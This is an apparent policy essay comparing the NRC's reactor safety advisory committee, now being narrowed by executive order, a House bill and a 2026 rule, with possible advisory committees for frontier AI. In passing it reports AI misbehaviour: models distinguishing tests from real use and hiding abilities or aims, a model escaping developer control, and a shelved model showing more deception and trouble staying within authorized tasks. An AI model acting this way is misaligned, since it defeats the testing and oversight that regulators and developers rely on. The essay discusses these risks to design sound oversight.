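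The two bills would have worked the same way in easy cases, but differently when the commissioners wanted a quick approval and the committee had doubts, as in the Fermi dispute of 1956. The commissioners could have avoided an unfavorable report under the 1974 bill by not requesting one, while the 1975 bill would have let the committee report without being asked.

Bowen and colleagues favor the 1975 version. They argue that the commissioners lack the committee's range of technical knowledge and would probably ask the staff which applications deserved a review, and the staff might prefer that nobody check their work. They also worry that, under present conditions, leaving the choice to the commissioners could in effect leave it to the White House. They suggest that the staff and the committee meet early to discuss whether a review is worthwhile, with the committee having the final say.

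On balance the 1975 version looks safer, because an unnecessary review wastes some money and a few months, while a review that the commissioners avoid could leave a serious hazard unexamined. The committee may be a poor judge of when its review is unnecessary, since its members presumably think their work is useful and are paid by the day. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, a newsletter article for investors, complains that the committee's work had grown far beyond what Congress required. But the NRC wrote much of that extra work into its own regulations, and the committee chose to shorten its renewal reviews. The commissioners would also still control its budget.

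Most recent proposals nevertheless follow the 1974 bill. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's plan and the ACRS Reform Act of 2024 would leave the choice to the NRC. Idaho National Laboratory's plan would in effect do the same, and would also, perhaps by accident, remove the requirement to publish the committee's reports. The Energy Innovation Reform Project and the Center for the National Interest proposed limiting reviews to "new and novel applications only" but did not say who would decide which applications qualify.

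### Executive Order 14300 and the House bill

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which set the 18-month limit, on 23 May 2025. Section 4(b) required the NRC to reduce the committee to the minimum personnel and functions that the law requires, and to focus its licensing reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". Bowen and colleagues note that the order did not specify who would decide which issues qualify.

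The committee began narrowing its work almost at once. A notice for its July 2025 meeting already referred to the order, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Experts Meet, Ditch the Dull Reviews* (2025). The NRC then began excusing plants from committee reviews that its own regulations still required. In March 2026 it exempted the license renewal of Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant in California. Learn Laws' *NRC Grants Exemption from ACRS Review for Diablo Canyon Nuclear Power Plant* (2026) notes that a committee report would have been part of the public record.

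Congress can repeal the mandatory review of new reactors, which an executive order cannot do. On 9 July 2026 Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (H.R. 9613; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Under the bill, the committee would review an application only if the commissioners specifically asked. It could propose other work but could start it only at their request. The commissioners would also name the chair, whom the members now elect. Any report on an application would still be public.

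Under the bill, the committee must focus, where practicable, on novel issues it has not acted on before. That could discourage the kind of long follow-up the committee gave NuScale's reactor.

Harshbarger says the bill would stop the committee from duplicating work the NRC has already done. At the subcommittee debate on 14 July, Kathy Castor of Florida, the panel's senior Democrat, supported the focus on novel issues but opposed limiting the committee to application reviews directed by the NRC, saying she could not support a proposal that would "silence" it. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York cited two problems the committee had found on its own, the cooling vulnerability at NuScale and a corrosion issue at Hermes 2. These examples only partly support Castor's point. Both reactors had new features, so the commissioners might well have asked for a review, but they could not have requested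 work on a problem nobody had yet noticed.

Democrats also said the NRC was losing the expertise that the critics' argument relies on. Robert Menendez Jr. of New Jersey said more than 400 career staff had left since January 2025, with safety teams among the hardest hit. If he is right, this is a poor time to remove a second check on the staff's work.

The subcommittee approved the bill by voice vote. In early September the full Energy and Commerce Committee sent it to the House, as Congresswoman Diana Harshbarger's office announced in *Harshbarger's Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act Advances Through Energy and Commerce Committee* (2026). The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027.

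If the bill does pass, it could have a much larger effect when combined with the executive order. Bowen and colleagues observe that the order limits the committee to the minimum the law requires. Without the mandatory review, the law would not require the committee to review any new reactor.

### The rule of November 2026

On 17 November 2026 the NRC published a direct final rule adding the order's limits to its regulations. A direct final rule takes effect without a separate proposal stage unless the agency receives significant adverse comments. Gayed gives the Federal Register citation as 91 FR 73647.

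The rule cannot change the Atomic Energy Act, so the committee must still review every application for a new power reactor or testing facility. According to Gayed, the rule ends the mandatory review of license renewals, which let existing plants run for another 20 years, and of renewals for early site permits and standard designs. It also cuts the committee's triennial reviews of NRC safety research and stops the committee from starting general studies without the commissioners' approval. Gayed says the rule also targets the NRC's duty to answer the committee's proposals for new regulations within 90 days.

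Gayed reports much larger savings from research reviews than from the 85 expected license renewals in his headline. The estimate for each renewal is 87.5 hours of review and $23,000 in travel, or about 7,400 hours for all 85. The research reviews account for 73,100 hours, roughly ten times as many, worth $16.1 million.

The part on license renewals is fairly easy to defend. The plants have run for decades, the NRC was already granting exemptions, and Bowen and colleagues themselves suggest revisiting that requirement. The commissioners can still ask for a review of an unusual case.

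The new limits on subject matter are harder to justify. The rule excludes off-site emergency preparedness, physical security and routine radiation protection from the committee's scope. The committee's 1966 advice on emergency planning would probably be out of scope today.

The ban on self-directed studies may also conflict with the law. The NRC's page on the committee quotes the statutory duty to advise on the hazards of "proposed or existing reactor facilities", and those words do not require the committee to wait for a request. Harshbarger's bill would add that requirement. Castor's objection to the bill applies equally to this part of the rule.

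The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the change in the agency's announcement, which Newsroom America published as *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). He called the committee an important independent source of expertise and said the rule "focuses that expertise where it matters most" while helping the agency decide on time. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, said the rule reflected the committee's mission of advising on the safety of advanced reactors, and that the committee was well placed to remain a science-based group of experts. His support carries some weight because he knows the workload, but it is one chairman's statement rather than a committee report, and it appeared in a press release from the agency whose commissioners appoint the members.

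The NRC is taking comments until 17 December 2026. The changes take effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections force the NRC to withdraw the rule.

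## What would an equivalent committee for frontier AI do, and who has proposed one?

An equivalent committee would review the evidence that a frontier AI model is safe, publish its advice and leave the decision to someone else. Several proposals for AI oversight borrow from nuclear regulation, but none of the prominent ones names the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards as its model. Most draw instead on the NRC as a whole, which can refuse a license, or on a different nuclear board.

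### The proposals and the models they name

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an independent AI agency in June 2026. In an interview with the Bucks County Beacon, he compared it with the NRC and with the agencies that regulate electricity and aviation. All of those agencies make binding rules, so his proposal is closer to the NRC than to the committee that advises it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) also starts from the NRC. His commission would probably have five members, and it could investigate and fine companies and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. He leaves open whether it would license models. The commission might also have to report on AI's dangers within 90 days, perhaps in classified and public versions. This reporting duty is the part of his plan closest to the committee's work, but he doesn't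 mention an outside panel.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes safeguards in case the US government takes over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. The project would answer to a board modeled partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal body of up to five experts that oversees nuclear weapons facilities. The Department of Energy must give that board access and respond to its recommendations, but it can reject them. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is in a very similar position. The AGI board would have more power, because it could forbid a large training run or the internal use of a model.

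Part of the argument for a binding board comes from 1945, when four physicists advised the Interim Committee, which in turn advised the president on nuclear energy and the use of the atomic bomb. The physicists were not full members, and nobody had to follow their recommendations. Hastings-Woodhouse fears that experts in such a position are only tokens. That worry is reasonable for advisers in general, but the physicists gave their advice in secret, while the influence of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards depends heavily on its reports being public.

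ControlAI, a campaign group, wants a regulator that would license frontier developers and could charge them fees, as the Food and Drug Administration charges drug companies. It also proposes a Scientific Advisory Group, which sounds more like the reactor committee, but licensing is the main safeguard in its plan.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. At first, developers would voluntarily share models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. Independent experts would sit on the board, but industry would probably supply most of the money.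 The reactor committee differs because applicants don't pay it directly and it cannot reject their applications.

Within days, Claims Journal (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

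OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint proposes powers closest to the committee's. They would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests frontier models. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), the plan would require CAISI to evaluate a frontier model before its release but would not let CAISI block it. The review would therefore be mandatory and its result advisory, as the committee's reactor reviews have been since 1957. But the reviewers would be government employees, so they would resemble the NRC staff more than the committee.

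### Whom the committee would advise

An AI committee would have no equivalent of the NRC to advise, because no US agency has general legal power to license AI models. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* quotes Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts as saying that no federal law governs how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful systems. There was still no such law in early December 2026.

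CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers. The department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI has no statute of its own, but Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would write the office into law and authorize money for it. Until Congress passes such a bill, an administration could presumably shrink CAISI or give its work to someone else.

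President Trump's executive order of June 2026 partly did so. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) notes that the order gave CAISI no role. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* explains that developers may give the government access to a model 30 days before release, and that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers. The order expressly rules out a licensing system.

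In practice, the government has been holding up releases anyway. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". In one case the White House used export-control law to make Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to its Mythos and Fable 5 models. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Anthropic then shut out all users to avoid breaking the order. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

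This is a little like the AEC's secrecy over the Fermi permit. A committee could therefore be useful before Congress creates a licensing agency. But it would need its own statute, or officials could stop consulting it as soon as it embarrassed them.

Congress is also considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release, which makes it the closest to nuclear licensing. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, while the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organizations. A committee could review the evidence under any of the three bills.

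### When a review would start

The nearest equivalents to the committee's construction and operating reviews would be a review before training and another before use. But companies use new models internally before releasing them, often to speed up their own research.

Hassabis and the June order would start the review shortly before release, which would miss this internal use. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that serious harm could come earlier, for instance if someone stole an unreleased model or it escaped its developer's control. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* reports early signs that AI is accelerating AI development, which makes internal use even more important. The SAFE AI Act would have models tested before internal use as well as before release.

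Before training, a committee can review only a plan, and developers can't reliably predict what the model will be able to do. The committee could ask how the developer expects to find out, which is roughly what the reactor committee asked about the Fermi reactor in 1956. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes votes before and after the main training run, before internal use, and whenever the model gains access to new systems or data. That schedule may suit one government project, but a part-time committee overseeing several companies would struggle to keep up with it.

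The best time for the main review is probably when internal use begins, because by then there is a model to test and few people depend on it. The law would need to define internal use carefully, since engineers try out a model throughout its development. It could set the start of internal use as the point when people outside a small testing team get access.

Someone must also decide which models to review. Under the June order, one official chooses. The July version of the FRONTIER Act starts from a fixed threshold of more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A fixed threshold makes it harder for officials to skip an awkward case, but it could miss a capable model trained more efficiently. Hassabis would use benchmark scores and update them regularly.

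Newsroom America reported that the NRC is now focusing on first-of-a-kind designs. The same focus would not narrow an AI committee's list of cases much, because most frontier models are new in some way. A legal threshold would work better if the committee could also add cases that fell below it.

### What members could see and publish

A reactor company hands over its documents because it needs a license, but AI companies have more choice about what they share. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) says AI companies grant outside access at their own discretion, under nondisclosure agreements, one release at a time. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to let a licensed verifier see unredacted material at any time.

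Outside evaluators can get close access to AI models when companies agree to it. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, notes that METR, an independent evaluator, spent a month with unreleased models at four labs in spring 2026.

Committee members could manage with less than that. If they worked as the reactor committee does, they would mostly read other people's test results and question the people who produced them. They would seldom need the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Limiting their access matters because a body with early access to every lab's models would be a prime target for spies, as the Council on Foreign Relations piece warns.

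Publication is harder for AI than for reactors because a detailed account of how a model helps someone break into a network could help an attacker. The committee could publish its conclusion and main reasons while withholding the method. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that some disclosure is possible. According to Gadinis, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (a general way around the model's safeguards), and published the result.

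The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let developers redact their own transparency reports to protect trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A company could use those exceptions to hide a lot of bad news. For a committee report, the developer should be able to request redactions, but someone else should decide whether to grant them.

### Finding experts, and making someone answer them

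The committee's recusal rules would work less well for AI. A reactor expert who has worked for one manufacturer can sit out reviews of that manufacturer's designs. But an AI expert who owns shares in OpenAI also has an interest in the review of Anthropic's next model, because so few companies compete at the frontier. Members would probably have to give up their shares in all of these companies and any paid work for them.

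That would shrink an already small pool of experts, since many of them work at the companies. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on structured arguments that a model is safe, notes that reviewers who are more independent may have less time and less hands-on experience with the models.

It is also less clear who counts as an expert. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against assuming that a good publication record in machine learning qualifies someone to judge catastrophic risk. In a survey of 111 AI experts, most had not heard of basic ideas about such risk. Those who knew these ideas tended to see more danger, so choosing members for that knowledge would tilt the committee toward concern. A mixed panel that publishes its dissents seems better than one whose members agree because of how officials chose them.

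NRC staff reply to the reactor committee in writing. An AI developer usually decides whether to release its own model, so it should have to reply to an AI committee too. The developer could accept each recommendation or explain why it doesn't, and publish its reply before release.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act includes a faster process for urgent dangers. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days.

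### Where the comparison with reactors is weak

The most obvious difference is speed. Most AI proposals allow 30 days or less for a review, far less than the reactor committee has usually taken over a large reactor. The model may also change after the review. To keep up, an AI committee would have to examine each company's testing methods in advance and use the review to examine what was new about the model.

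AI also lacks agreed safety standards. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a reactor designer must show that large core meltdowns would happen less than once in 10,000 years. The test in the July version of the FRONTIER Act is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the Act sets no numerical limit on that risk.

But regulators had no such figure for reactors in 1957 either. The committee relied on judgment and rough rules, and engineers developed better methods over the following decades. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, another 2025 paper, which borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency, argues that tests can provide evidence about a particular model even though scientists disagree about the risks of future AI. The lack of standards is therefore a weak objection to an expert committee and, if anything, a reason to have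 one.

A more serious problem is that a model, unlike the boron in a reactor, may behave differently when people test it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can distinguish tests from real use, and warns that they may hide their abilities or aims. A committee would have to ask how the testers had ruled this out, and the testers may not yet have a good answer.

Some opponents of nuclear-style rules for AI say that regulation stifled nuclear power by making reactors slow and expensive to build, though others put more of the blame on high interest rates, weak demand for electricity and badly run construction projects. Even if the opponents are right, their objection applies mainly to agencies that can withhold a license, which the reactor committee cannot do. The committee has also usually accounted for only a small share of licensing time.

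The objection would apply to an AI committee if the law banned release until the committee had reported but set no deadline, because slow members would then have a veto in practice. Congress could avoid this by letting the developer release the model after a fixed period, although some developers might then answer the committee's questions slowly until the period ended.

### What the Supreme Court's ruling changes

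Trump v. Slaughter, the 2026 ruling that lets the president remove the heads of independent agencies, is a serious problem for anyone who wants an independent AI regulator. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, concludes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. Sunstein also thinks Congress probably cannot make the commission he proposes independent. He suggests that the president could publicly promise not to fire its members without cause, but admits that nobody could enforce the promise.

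The law is less clear for people who only give advice. In Buckley v. Valeo (1976), the Supreme Court described federal officers as people who exercise significant authority under US law, and an adviser who cannot bind anyone arguably has no such authority. Congress might therefore have more freedom to protect such advisers from removal, but this is far from settled.

As with the reactor committee, legal duties to hold a review and publish it would probably protect an AI committee better than job security would, and the ruling gives no obvious reason to think Congress could not impose them. But these duties would not stop a president from filling the committee with friendly members.

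Congress could avoid part of this problem by placing the experts in the legislative branch. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress nonpartisan technical advice. The president could not fire its staff, but Congress defunded the office in 1995. Gadinis proposes a standards board outside government, like the one for international accounting, whose members work full-time and give up their ties to firms. Public regulators can veto appointments to the accounting board but do not write its standards.

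### A worked example: GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the release, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

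Suppose Congress had already created an AI committee that reviewed models before wide internal use and again 30 days before release. For the first review, OpenAI would have sent its test results and its internal Safety Advisory Group's assessment. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), that group reviews the evidence for each deployment that OpenAI's safety framework covers and gives the company's leaders reasoned recommendations. CAISI would have added its own findings if it had tested the model. The committee might have had to request the alignment results separately, because the group's assessments focus on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them.

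The members would have questioned OpenAI's engineers, partly in closed session, and then published a letter. The public could have read how often the model deceived people in tests, whether the members trusted those tests, and what monitoring they wanted while OpenAI's staff used the model. Any dissents would have followed, along with OpenAI's reply. The test questions and training methods would have stayed secret.

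The review before release would have produced much less. For an October release, the papers would have been due between 1 September and 1 October, so by 28 September the committee would have had them for at most 27 days, and perhaps not at all. OpenAI's decision would then have ended the review, since there was no release left to judge. If the law had required only this second review, the public might have read nothing from the committee.

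OpenAI held the model back without any committee to advise it. If the company had released it despite the test results, the committee could not have stopped the release, but customers and members of Congress would have had the experts' objections that day.

The first letter would also have helped the committee judge the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026). The committee could have asked whether OpenAI had fixed the cause of the deception or had only trained the new model to pass the same tests. It would have had to ask quickly, because the new model came out 34 to 63 days after the news about the old one.
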